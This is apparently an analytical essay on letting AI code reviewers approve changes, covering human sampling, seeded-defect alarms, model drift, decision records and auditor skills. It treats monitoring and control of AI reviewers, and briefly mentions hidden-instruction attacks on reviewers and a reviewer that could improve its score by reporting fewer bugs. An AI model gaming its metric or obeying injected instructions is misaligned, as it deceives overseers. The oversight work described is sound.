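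AI reviewers can read every change in its full context at any hour. Monperrus argues that they can now serve every purpose of code review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge within a team. Yang and colleagues report that the best AI reviewer's share of bugs found on CRBugBench rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July. As AI reviewers catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, but human review costs as much as before.

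Monperrus accepts that AI reviewers miss defects, and proposes running several independent ones and requiring them all to agree. He would also train them to report uncertainty. He would give the security decision to a model specialised in finding vulnerabilities where the reviewer may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code.

These answers are weaker than the rest of his case. Requiring reviewers to agree helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and models miss many of the same defects. Having a model report low confidence helps only with defects that lower its confidence. A specialised model may well find more vulnerabilities, but he offers no evidence that it would find those that the model writing the code tends to produce. He also calls AI reviews deterministic, but PRGuard's verdicts differed between runs on about a fifth of vulnerable changes. He concedes that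 nobody has a complete defence against instructions hidden in the code, a kind of attack that doesn't work on human reviewers.

His criticism of routine human approval is more convincing, and the experiment by Braz and colleagues supports it. But the same experiment undermines the conclusion that human review isn't worth having, because a single instruction raised detection of one flaw from 3% to 46%. A company could ask people for fewer reviews and give each one a specific purpose.

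Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable. People would review other changes only when the AI reviewer reports uncertainty or the change crosses an explicit risk threshold. If the AI approved all of these changes without reporting uncertainty, only the threshold would still trigger human review.

### Purpose, context and accountability

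One reason to keep people involved is that reviewers sometimes need information that isn't in the code. A colleague who knows how the support team works might object to the mistaken ticket about payment details, but an AI reviewer that has only the ticket and the code has little reason to. Monperrus himself reserves human review for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen.

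Missing context also causes more ordinary errors. Yang and colleagues found cases where AI reviewers trusted a misleading description or comment, or overlooked how the rest of the repository behaved. A company can give the AI reviewer more documents, but engineers know much about a system that they never wrote down.

Monperrus replies that reviewers of individual pull requests seldom deal with architecture or ethics anyway, and that design reviews, requirements work and monitoring after release are better places to handle both. He is probably right about planned decisions. But the data leak in Customer.io's background job was an accident, and a design review held before anyone wrote the code could not have caught it.

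Accountability is separate from finding defects. Legal and company rules usually assume that a named person made the decision, and Monperrus accepts that an automated approval leaves a gap in accountability when a change causes harm. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers of AI-authored pull requests consistently asked who would own the code after the merge. Naming an owner settles who must repair and explain any damage, but it doesn't make the change safer if the owner never read it. Intercom also points out that people have approved changes that caused outages.

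### Sending people the changes that need them

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer read. The selection should follow fixed rules wherever possible, for the reasons given in the discussion of guardrails. The CRBugBench results suggest some rules beyond a list of sensitive paths. AI reviewers found fewer bugs in changes that were large, mixed different kinds of file or work, or were meant to fix an earlier bug. A program can recognise most of these kinds of change.

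The person reviewing such a change should also know what to look for. A request that says only "Please approve" encourages the kind of review in which only one person in 33 noticed the leaked data. A request such as "check whether a user could reach another customer's records" gives the reviewer a specific security task without revealing what the AI decided.

### A blind sample

For the remaining changes, a company can have people review a random sample without seeing the AI's verdict. The sample should come from all submitted changes, and a program should draw it before the AI reviewer runs. If the sample contained only approved changes, the people reviewing it would know the AI had approved every change.

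AI comments normally appear on the pull request, so the human reviewer needs a separate copy without them. The copy should also leave out the author's name and job title. The reviewer records a verdict and a reason before seeing the AI's, and the change can't merge in the meantime. If the two verdicts differ, a third person decides without knowing which came from the AI.

The cost is easy to calculate:

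weekly hours = changes per week × share sampled × minutes per review / 60

A company with 2,000 changes a week that samples 5% of them has 100 to review. At 20 minutes each, that takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. The reviews by unaided developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues took longer, so the table also gives the hours at their median of 37 minutes:

| Share of 2,000 weekly changes | Changes reviewed | Hours at 20 minutes each | Hours at 37 minutes each |
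|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 7 | 12 |
| 5% | 100 | 33 | 62 |
| 10% | 200 | 67 | 123 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 667 | 1,233 |

A 5% sample therefore needs roughly one full-time reviewer, or nearly two at the slower pace. Reviewing everything would take at least 17 people working 40 hours a week on nothing else.

Human reviewers catch few defects directly by checking the sample. At the running example's rates, each week's 100 sampled changes include about two defective ones, and the AI reviewer wrongly approves one of these every two weeks. If people find half of the defects, they will discover about one false approval a month. The main benefit is a continuing estimate of the AI's errors that its own verdicts haven't influenced. The sample also includes about six defective changes a month that the AI blocks, and the share of these that people catch shows how good the human reviewers are.

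The results can also help a company decide which kinds of change no longer need human review. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/*q* clean audits of a kind of task before anyone claims that it needs no review, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate. This is the rule of three, solved for the number of audits. If a company can accept defects in 0.5% of dependency updates, it needs about 600 clean audits of them, or 1,200 if its auditors find only half of the defects.

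### Workload limits and seeded defects for people

The 33 hours should be split among several people. With six reviewers, each would spend about five and a half hours a week on 17 changes. Nobody has established how many reviews a person can do before attention slips, so a company has to set a limit and adjust it. When the queue exceeds the limit, changes should wait. Otherwise reviewers will probably clear it as they did at the company in He and colleagues' study, by approving more changes without writing more comments.

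Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent-written changes, and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. A long run isn't suspicious in itself, because if 98% of changes are sound, a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of approving 50 in a row.

Seeded defects are a better test of attention for both human and AI reviewers. A tester adds a few defective changes to the human queue each week and counts how many the reviewers stop. A program must prevent these changes from merging even if reviewers approve them. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not when, and the company should use the results to judge the process rather than to punish individuals.

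The same tests can measure how much the AI's verdict influences human reviewers. For each seeded defect, a program randomly decides whether the reviewer sees a false AI approval or no verdict. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of the defects when they see no verdict and 30% when they see an approval. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 93 seeded defects in each group, or nine months of testing at five defects a week. A smaller company could finish sooner by giving several reviewers the same defects, as long as the reviewers don't discuss them.

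## Monitoring and records after launch

An AI reviewer can get worse after it is tested, even if nobody at the company meant to change it, and its reviews may read as well as before. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies failures that AI teams tend to overlook, points out that counting failed requests won't detect such a decline, because the model still answers every request. It says the decline goes unnoticed for anywhere from a day to several weeks.

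### Why a reviewer gets worse

A reviewer may be running on a different model from the one the company tested. The company may have chosen the new model, or its system may have switched automatically, as Cloudflare's does when a model is overloaded. The provider can also change a model without telling customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers make their models available. A program sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to various next words. It flagged unusually large shifts in the average probabilities between consecutive 24-hour periods.

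The program flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked some of the providers, and none confirmed a specific change. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether the answers got worse.

Changing an AI tool's instructions can do harm that the developer's usual tests don't detect. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company removed the instruction after four days. A month earlier, it had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium,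 a change it reversed after users complained. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so a log that recorded only the name would not have shown either change.

Reviewers also get worse as people teach them what to ignore. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, lets security teams write "memories" for its AI. When a developer dismisses a finding and explains why, the product can also propose a memory for an administrator to approve. Semgrep's *Inside the AI Memories Security Teams Are Writing* describes a memory that covers every finding in a directory of development tools. If someone later puts production code in that directory, the memory may hide real defects in that code.

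Such lists tend to grow. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) followed nine years of edits to a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. An exclusion was just as likely to last when its rule was the only one covering a type of attack. The incentives are similar for AI reviewers. Adding an exclusion stops a nuisance today, while removing one requires somebody to check whether it's still needed. Rewind's 90-day expiry is a sensible way to address this.

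In the same study, an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the file-path exclusions just by choosing a filename. An auditor should check whether the author of a change could make a suppression apply to that change.

Some reviewers now adjust themselves, such as Bugbot, which learns rules from feedback and is made by the code editor company Cursor. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao measures its quality by the share of reported bugs that developers resolve before merging. That share has risen from 52% to nearly 80%. The measure leaves out bugs that Bugbot never reports, so a reviewer could improve its score by learning to report less.

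The codebase can also change while the reviewer stays the same. Cloudflare lets teams put project-specific review instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, and warns that these files go out of date fast. If a team adopts a new test framework without updating the file, the AI keeps reviewing code against the old one. Earlier decisions go out of date too. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) used synthetic change histories to test a shortcut that treats a review comment as settled once the line it refers to has changed. The shortcut wrongly counted 72.9% of still-present problems as resolved, including every problem that had gone away and come back.

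More defects can get through even if the reviewer's error rates don't change. If a new coding agent doubles the share of defective changes from 2% to 4%, the reviewer in the running example will make 100 false approvals in 10,000 changes instead of 50.

### Faults at the model provider

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a provider's faults in unusual detail. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began sending 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two other bugs began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other could stop the model from considering the most probable next word.

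Users complained from early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations didn't show the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, the company had identified the causes by 12 September, 38 days after the first bug began. A customer using the model to approve changes could not have told which approvals came from a faulty server. Some customers were also affected more than others, because once a user's request went to the wrong server, their later requests tended to go there too.

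A later case shows that a decline can have several small causes rather than one large one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints about its coding tool. The team found that some older hardware performed slightly worse and that a bug that made answers switch languages affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also having more conversations long enough for the tool to replace them with a summary, which lowers accuracy. After improving its feedback tool, the team could trace individual complaints to the hardware that had produced the answer, which an outside customer can't do.

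The most recent case, from March and April 2026, involved software around the model. Besides the two changes already described, Anthropic introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The bug affected Claude Code and Anthropic's kit for building agents, but not customers who called the model directly. Two companies using the same model in the same week could therefore have gotten different results.

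### A monitoring plan

No single measurement covers all of these causes, so a company needs several:

| Signal | What it detects | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set, rerun at every change of model, instructions or policy | Harm from a change the company knows about | Before the change takes effect |
| Steady stream of seeded defects | A large rise in misses, whatever the cause | One to several weeks |
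| Re-review of randomly chosen approvals | Defects nobody thought to seed, and a rise in defective changes | Months |
| Escaped defects | Real failures and how they got through | Weeks to years after approval |
| Override rate | More false blocks, or more people bypassing the reviewer | Days |
| Approval rate | A gross failure, such as approving everything | Hours to days |

When rerunning the test set, the company should change one thing at a time. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, rates changing the model and instructions at once as riskiest, because nobody can tell which change caused a decline. It recommends testing each change separately and then both together. The company should run the same tests on the fallback models.

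Comparing the old and new versions case by case is more informative than comparing their totals. Suppose that, out of 200 defective changes, the new version misses 18 that the old one caught and catches 12 that the old one missed, so it misses six more overall. If the versions were equally good, the difference would have a standard deviation of about √(18 + 12), or 5.5, so six could easily be chance. But if 15 of those 18 changes lacked permission checks, the company should keep the old version for now.

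The company can't schedule tests for model changes it doesn't know about, but it can monitor for them cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues' method costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year, but it needs probabilities that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace supplied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for inputs on which the model is close to switching between answers, because even tiny changes to the model alter those answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method that sends every model the same fixed prompts and accumulates evidence over time. When one of these methods raises an alarm, the company reruns its own test set to see whether reviews have got worse.

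Re-reviewing random approvals can reveal unexpected problems but takes a long time. Suppose specialists re-review 100 approvals a week and the defective share doubles from 0.55% to 1.1%. Over 12 weeks, they would examine about 13 defective approvals instead of the usual six or seven. An alarm set to trigger at 12 identified defective approvals would catch the doubling about two thirds of the time if the specialists recognised every defect. If they recognised half, they would need about six months to have a similar chance of catching it.

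The approval rate is quick to read but barely changes when the reviewer misses more defects. If the reviewer in the running example began missing half of the defects instead of a quarter, its approval rate would rise from 90.7% to 91.2%. With 2,000 changes a week, chance alone moves the rate by about 0.65 percentage points in a typical week, so nobody would notice. But if a faulty update made the reviewer approve everything, the rate would jump to 100% the same day.

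A rise in overrides suggests more false blocks. A fall is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have improved or may have stopped blocking changes.

### Fifty seeded defects a week

Seeded defects give the earliest reliable warning of an unexpected decline in the reviewer's performance. A program submits them at random times throughout the week, from ordinary-looking accounts, so the reviewer can't distinguish them from real work. The simplest way to keep them out of the product is to submit them to a copy of the repository that has the same settings but no connection to deployment. The company also has to exclude them from its statistics and from any feedback the reviewer learns from.

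Suppose the company sends 50 seeded defects a week and the reviewer normally misses 10% of them. This is lower than its 25% miss rate on real defects, because seeded defects are often easier. The company expects five misses a week and sets an alarm at ten. If *p* is the true miss rate and reviews are independent, the chance of an alarm in any week is:

P(10 or more misses) = 1 − Σ C(50, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 0 to 9

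Here C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 50 defects the reviewer misses. The results are:

| True miss rate | Alarm in a given week | Alarm within two weeks | Alarm within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (normal) | 2.5% | 5% | 9% |
| 15% | 21% | 37% | 61% |
| 20% | 56% | 80% | 96% |
| 30% | 96% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

A false alarm would occur a little more than once a year. If the miss rate doubled to 20%, the alarm would go off in any given week about 56% of the time, and at least once within two weeks about 80% of the time. Setting the alarm at eight misses would raise the weekly figure to 81%, but it would also cause about six false alarms a year, and people would probably start to ignore them.

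At 2,000 changes a week, the reviewer in the running example makes about ten false approvals a week. If it started missing twice as many defects, it would make 20, and the alarm would take 1.8 weeks on average to go off. During that delay, about 18 more defective changes than usual would get through.

The weekly alarm is poor at catching a small decline. An alarm set at 27 misses out of 200 over four weeks does better. It would catch a rise in the miss rate to 15% about three quarters of the time, compared with 61% for four weekly alarms, and would cause slightly fewer false alarms.

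The reviewer can also get worse at catching one kind of defect without the total number of misses rising enough to set off the main alarm. Suppose ten of the 50 defects are omitted permission checks, and the reviewer starts missing half of those instead of a tenth. The main alarm would sound in only about 40% of weeks. A separate alarm that sounds at four or more misses out of those ten would sound in 83% of weeks, and in 1.3% of weeks if the reviewer had not got worse. Five such alarms, one for each kind of defect, would raise the false alarm rate to about 6% of weeks, so a company should reserve them for the defects it fears most.

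Faults that affect only some requests are the hardest to detect. If a fault like Anthropic's affected 16% of reviews for a week, and the reviewer missed 30% of defects in those reviews, its overall miss rate would be 13.2%. The alarm would have only a 12% chance of sounding that week.

### What each decision record needs

After an alarm or a missed defect, the company has to find out what happened in reviews that ended weeks ago. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) illustrates the usual difficulty with an invented company of 60 engineers. Its security team asks whether the AI reviewer ever flagged a real security issue that someone dismissed. Nobody can answer because dismissals aren't recorded. The proposed protocol would store each dismissal with the name of the person who made it, a category such as "false positive" and a reason.

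A full record of one decision contains the following:

| Item | What to store | What it lets an auditor find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change | Identifiers of the submitted version and of the main version it was compared with | Whether the code that merged is the code the AI reviewed |
| Model | Provider, exact version, effort setting, any fallback, and the version of the software around the model | Which other approvals came from the same setup |
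| Instructions | Versions of the prompts, repository instruction files, learned rules and suppressions | Whether an edit preceded the error |
| Policy | Versions of the path lists, size limits and approval rubric | Whether the change was eligible for AI approval |
| Code shown | The filtered diff, and every file, ticket and search result the reviewer read | Whether it could have seen the defect |
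| Findings | All of them, including those that an agent or suppression removed | Whether any agent noticed the defect |
| Verdict | The decision, its time, and which agents finished | Whether the review was complete |
| Rule outcomes | The result of each guardrail | Whether a rule failed or didn't apply |
| Human actions | Approvals, dismissals, overrides and the merge, with names and reasons | Who decided what, and why |

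The record must include failed and repeated runs. Otherwise, an approval that an author obtained on the fourth attempt looks the same as one obtained on the first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against deleting such cases, because a later investigator can't tell the agent's failures from those of the equipment around it. It also recommends giving the record format its own version number and marking whether missing evidence was withheld under a policy or never captured. Storing every fragment of the model's output is a mistake, since thousands of entries can make the decision hard to find.

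Ordinary monitoring data can't replace these records. Cloudflare's tracking program gives up on a message after two seconds and discards some when more than 50 are waiting, so it never delays a merge. That is reasonable for counting reviews and costs, but the lost entries might include one an auditor needs. A stricter design would save the decision record before posting the approval and withhold the approval if saving failed.

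*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for agent logs that reveal tampering. At a minimum, neither the reviewer's account nor the developers should be able to edit the records. The company also has to keep the records long enough to trace defects found late. For example, if it deletes them after 30 days, it can't trace a defect found after 90.

### Why rerunning the review is not enough

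An auditor who doubts an old approval may not be able to check it by submitting the same change again, because the provider may have retired the model or altered it under the same name. The reviewer's instructions and suppressions, and the repository and tickets it searches, may also have changed.

Restoring all of these wouldn't guarantee the same answer. Even with a model's randomness set to zero, its calculations can vary slightly because providers process several customers' requests together and send successive requests to different machines. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks, and the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating. A small difference early in a review can lead the model to open different files and reach a different verdict.

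If the rerun blocks the change, the original review may still have followed the correct procedure and approved the change by chance. If the rerun approves the change, the auditor doesn't learn whether the original reviewer saw the relevant code.

The auditor answers these questions from the stored evidence instead. The auditor reads the code the AI received, checks whether it contained the defect, and compares it with the findings. The auditor can then rerun the ordinary program that turned the findings into a verdict, because it follows fixed rules and gives the same result for the same input. *Brain API* (2026) tested this idea on an agent system built by its own researchers. They reproduced the final selection in all ten decisions they tried, using only the stored records. They also tried to answer six questions an auditor might ask, such as which alternatives the system had considered.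 They could answer all six from the records but only two from an ordinary log. But they reproduced only the step that applied a fixed rule to ranked options, so their result doesn't suggest that anyone can reproduce a model's judgement.

The stored material has to be the exact original. Git, the system most teams use to track code, identifies each version by a fingerprint calculated from its contents. A record can therefore hold the fingerprint instead of a copy, provided nobody deletes the version. Tickets and web pages aren't identified this way, so the company should save the text the reviewer read.

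### Tracing an escaped defect

Once engineers have found the change that introduced a defect, its record shows where the process failed:

| What the record shows | What to repair |
|---|---|
| A person overrode the AI or dismissed the finding | The human check, or the false blocks that led people to distrust the AI |
| The reviewer never received the relevant code | The diff filter, or the reviewer's access to other files |
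| It received the code and reported nothing | The model or its instructions |
| It reported the defect, but a suppression or another agent removed the finding | The suppression list, or the agent that combines findings |
| It reported the defect and still approved | The rubric or the severity rating |
| The merged code differs from the reviewed code | The rule that withdraws approval after new commits |

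Anthropic traced an escaped defect this way in April. The bug, which deleted Claude's reasoning, had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as tests at every level. Anthropic reran its AI reviewer on the responsible pull requests, this time with all the repositories needed to understand them. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't. This suggests that both the model and the missing code mattered. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many times it ran each model, and one run of each would be weak evidence because verdicts vary between runs. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer access to more repositories.

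Engineers would often choose the wrong repair if the record contained only the verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on patches that looked right but were wrong. At high effort, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. A company that saw only the 28 approvals might buy a stronger model, even though a stricter rule about which defects block a change could have stopped more than half of them.

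The next step is to search the records for other changes approved under the same conditions. If the reviewer missed a defect because a filter had removed the file, every approval involving that kind of file needs another look. The company should also add the defect to its test set.

A company that uses escaped defects to judge a trend should count them by month of approval, because a defect found today may have passed review a year ago under a different model. Recent months will look better than they are because some of their defects have not been found yet. If half of all escaped defects are found within 60 days of approval, a month's approvals will show only half of their eventual total after 60 days.

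### Narrowing, supervising and stopping approvals

A company should decide in advance what it will do when a signal gets worse, because people under pressure to ship will find reasons to wait. The response should match the strength of the evidence:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One weekly alarm, or a decline on one kind of test case | Narrow the permitted changes to those that could do little harm |
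| A confirmed decline, or a serious escaped defect whose cause probably affects other approvals | Require a person to approve every change, with the AI's verdict as an additional check |
| The reviewer approves everything, someone has stolen its credentials or manipulated it, or decision records are missing | Stop its approvals by removing the account's permission to give them |

A single alarm at ten misses justifies only a mild response, since the company expects a false alarm about once a year. It can check the alarm the same day by sending the reviewer another 100 seeded defects. If the reviewer misses 17 or more, the decline is very probably real. A reviewer with a normal miss rate would miss that many about 2% of the time, while one with a 20% miss rate would do so about 81% of the time.

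Most companies that adopted AI approval don't have enough human reviewers to read every change. Changes will have to wait instead of getting a hurried approval, and reviewers will have to take urgent repairs first.

When the company stops the AI's approvals, it should also hide the AI's comments, because a misleading review can influence the people who take over. It then has to re-review the changes the AI approved since its last good test result, starting with those on sensitive paths.

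An ordinary program should apply these restrictions, and staff should practise using it. When a model stops responding, Cloudflare's system switches to another and, after two minutes, sends the failed one a single request to see whether it has recovered. That mechanism reacts only to failed requests, but a company could use the same approach for bad verdicts too. A reviewer that has lost its approval rights would keep reviewing seeded defects and real changes in shadow mode until it passed.

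The company needs a demanding standard for restoring approvals. A reviewer that still missed 20% of seeded defects would have about a 20% chance of staying below the alarm for two weeks in a row. Over four weeks, that chance falls to about 4%, while a reviewer that had recovered would pass about 91% of the time. The company can send all 200 defects in a day or two instead of waiting four weeks, but the test might then miss an intermittent fault.

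## Skills for auditing an AI reviewer

Auditors have to write the seeded defects, read the sampled approvals and decide what an alarm means. This work draws on application security, statistics, build and release systems, language models and audit practice. Few people are good at all five, and an auditor who lacks one can produce a report that looks professional but contains a badly wrong number.

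### What each task requires

Writing realistic seeded defects takes knowledge of application security. A tester who doesn't know how missing permission checks arise may simulate one by deleting an existing check. The deletion is visible in the diff, so the test is weak evidence of whether a reviewer would notice a check that nobody wrote. The same tester might also accept a vague comment such as "possible authorization issue" as a correct diagnosis.

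An auditor needs statistics to decide how many cases to test and to interpret the result. Suppose an auditor writes five defects, copies each into 20 files and reports a miss rate of 20% for the 100 cases. If the cases were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 13% and 29%. But if the reviewer treats all copies of a defect alike, it has missed one defect out of five, and the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 62%.

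An auditor also needs to know build and release systems well enough to find every route by which a change can reach users. For example, a company may protect its main branch with a path rule but build urgent fixes from a separate release branch that has no such rule. An auditor who submits test changes only to the main branch will conclude that the rule works.

Comparing versions of the model or its instructions requires experience with language models. A newcomer might paste 50 diffs into the chat version of the same model and ask whether each is safe. The deployed reviewer has different instructions, can open other files and may use a different effort setting, so the chat results don't apply to it. The newcomer might also run each case only once and attribute an improvement to a new instruction when a second run would not have shown it.

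Audit practice is mostly about evidence that other people can check. To sample approvals, the auditor needs a complete list of them. Someone without audit experience may accept a spreadsheet from the team that runs the reviewer. If that spreadsheet leaves out a dozen repositories, the sample will not reveal any defects there. An experienced auditor would compare the spreadsheet's total with the code host's log before drawing the sample.

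### Security engineers, IT auditors and machine-learning evaluators

People usually come to this work from one of three jobs:

| Background | Usually knows | Has to learn | Likely early mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | How flaws arise and how attackers use them | Sampling and uncertainty | Reports the worst defect found but no error rate |
| IT auditor | Evidence, access rights and written findings | Reading code, and testing a system whose answers vary | Confirms that the company has a policy on AI approval without testing the verdicts |
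| Machine-learning evaluator | Test sets, error rates and comparisons between versions | What makes a flaw exploitable, and how code reaches users | Measures the model well but overlooks that an author can remove it from the approval rule |

The security engineer probably needs the least extra training. A few weeks of study can cover most of the statistics in this kind of audit, while learning to recognise a missing permission check in unfamiliar code takes much longer. IT auditors may have to change their methods as well as add to them. Shah (2026) argues in *Evolving Internal Audit Methodology in the Age of AI* that internal audit methods, designed largely for manual, deterministic work, fit AI-enabled practices less and less well.

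### What credentials and frameworks cover

Only one of the four best-known credentials and frameworks is an exam for individuals. Judging by their issuers' public descriptions, none of the four tests whether a person can measure how often an AI system is wrong.

That exam is Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, governance and risk make up 33% of the exam, AI operations 46%, and audit tools and techniques 21%. The syllabus includes testing techniques for AI and sampling methods, so a certified auditor should at least know why a random sample matters. But none of the 23 tasks ISACA lists is to measure an error rate. The nearest is to evaluate how an organisation monitors and reports its metrics, which means checking figures somebody else produced.

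The format also limits what the exam can test. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours, according to *Advanced in AI Audit™ (AAIA™)*, a course page from the training provider Digicomp. Candidates can't build a test set or grade a diagnosis in that format. ISACA's official preparation course takes about 11 hours, which is reasonable for introducing experienced auditors to AI but far too short to teach someone to find security flaws.

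The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes an AI auditing framework, which is guidance rather than a qualification. In its summary of the current edition, the IIA (2024) lists five uses, including assessing an organisation's AI strategy, evaluating controls over data and algorithms, and providing assurance over AI-enabled processes. An auditor could measure false approvals as part of that assurance, but the summary doesn't mention error rates. The IIA's *Global Perspectives* (2021) lists "Measuring Performance" among the seven elements of an earlier edition. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) reports that the institute's newest tools are questionnaires for managers and boards, and a set of prompts for auditors who use AI in their own work.

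NICE is the US government's catalogue of cybersecurity jobs and skills. In December 2025, it gained a list of 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements on AI security (NIST, *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0*, 2025). *Impact of AI on Cybersecurity Jobs*, a blog post by the security company Network Intelligence, quotes some of the draft wording, including "Skill in identifying possible mistakes or hallucinations in AI-generated outputs". That skill helps an auditor judge one review, but estimating how often the reviewer makes mistakes is a different task. The next release added a job in supply-chain risk and a list of skills for building and releasing software securely, but no job in auditing AI (*NICE Framework Components v2.2.0*, 2026).

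ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for organisations that certify companies under ISO 42001, the AI management standard that Rewind follows. ISO/IEC (2025) requires each auditor to have four years of experience in IT or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training. Auditors must also have recently completed at least ten audit days or three management-system audits. They must understand how a company monitors and measures its AI management system, but the competence requirements don't cover statistics or error rates. A company can therefore hold a valid certificate while its AI reviewer misses half of all permission flaws. Every certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products.

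The US defence department comes much closer. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* describes a job that includes choosing metrics such as sensitivity, specificity and confidence levels, testing hypotheses statistically, and attacking AI tools under realistic conditions. The role is still listed in slides from an April 2026 summit, published by AFCEA (2026), a defence technology association. The description isn't an exam either, and it barely covers code review, but an employer could borrow its wording for a job advertisement.

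An employer would learn more from a short practical test than from any of these. The employer could give the candidate 20 reviews of defective changes and an hour to find the false approvals, separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones, and state how uncertain the resulting rates are.

### Demand for the work

Claims about demand for AI auditors come mostly from organisations that profit from training them. ISACA refers to "increasing demand" in an article promoting its own certificate. Tech Jack Solutions, a career-training site, claims that demand for AI assurance is growing faster than the supply of credible auditors. Either claim may be true, but neither is independent evidence. "AI assurance" also covers far more than testing AI code reviewers. Someone considering this career would learn more by counting current job advertisements that ask for error measurement.

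In *Collapsing the Security Review Cycle*, Anderson of Sigma Prime, a firm that audits Ethereum software, describes a client that uses language models to write code and releases critical changes every two weeks. Sigma Prime would normally allow about four weeks to review that much code. It can't ask the client to freeze the code for that long, so its engineers now review pull requests as they arrive, discuss them with the developers, and finish with a review of the complete final version. This takes the auditors more time in total, since they may read the same function three times, but the client waits less.

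Anderson writes that language models still miss about 20% of critical bugs, and that the manual review needed to find them takes about 60% of audit time. Anderson gives no data for the 20%, and Sigma Prime sells that manual review. The 20% figure is close to the 22% that the best model missed on SecPRBench, but it excludes bugs that both the models and Sigma Prime's engineers missed.

Working this closely with developers makes an auditor less independent, because an engineer who helped decide how to fix a flaw has a stake in the fix. To address this problem, ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certification bodies from advising clients on AI management or carrying out clients' internal audits. A company auditing its own AI reviewer could adopt a simpler version of this rule by not letting anyone who wrote the reviewer's instructions grade its verdicts.

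### A ten-day audit

Suppose a company's developers submit 2,000 changes a month, and its AI reviewer approves 1,460 of them with no human reviewer. The head of engineering wants the AI reviewer to approve payment code as well. The company asks for an audit within ten working days to help it decide whether to widen, narrow or suspend the AI reviewer's authority. The calculations below are real but use invented figures.

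| Kind of change | Submitted last month | Approved by AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency updates | 500 | 460 |
| Tests and documentation | 400 | 380 |
| Application code outside the listed paths | 900 | 620 |
| Listed sensitive paths, including payments | 200 | 0 |

Two security engineers, one of whom knows the release system well, work on the audit for all ten days. A machine-learning evaluator and an IT auditor each work on it for five days. Dividing the skills among team members this way is normal, and ISO/IEC 42006 likewise lets a certification team meet many of the standard's requirements collectively.

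| Days | Work | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree the scope and decision rules, check that the list of approvals is complete, draw the sample | IT auditor, evaluator |
| 1–3 | Write 60 different seeded defects and 60 matching controls | Security engineers |
| 4–5 | Run the cases on the main and fallback models, test the guardrails, grade the diagnoses | Security engineers, evaluator |
| 5–9 | Read the sampled approvals without seeing the AI's findings | Security engineers |
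| 6–8 | Check the decision records and the list of people who can bypass the rules | IT auditor |
| 9 | Calculate the error rates and their ranges | Evaluator |
| 10 | Check the facts with the reviewer's team and write the recommendation | Everyone |

The audit covers last month's AI approvals, the models and instructions that produced them, and the rules and permissions that applied to them. It doesn't cover changes that people approved.

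On the first day, before anyone has seen a result, the auditors and the head of engineering agree on what each outcome will mean:

- Suspend approvals if the AI alone can approve changes to a listed path and nobody can repair the rule within a day, or if the records don't show which changes it approved.
- Narrow its authority over any kind of change in which it approves more than a quarter of one type of seeded defect, or in which the sample contains a serious defect.
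- Widen its authority only if neither of these applies and it misses no more than 10% of each type of seeded defect.

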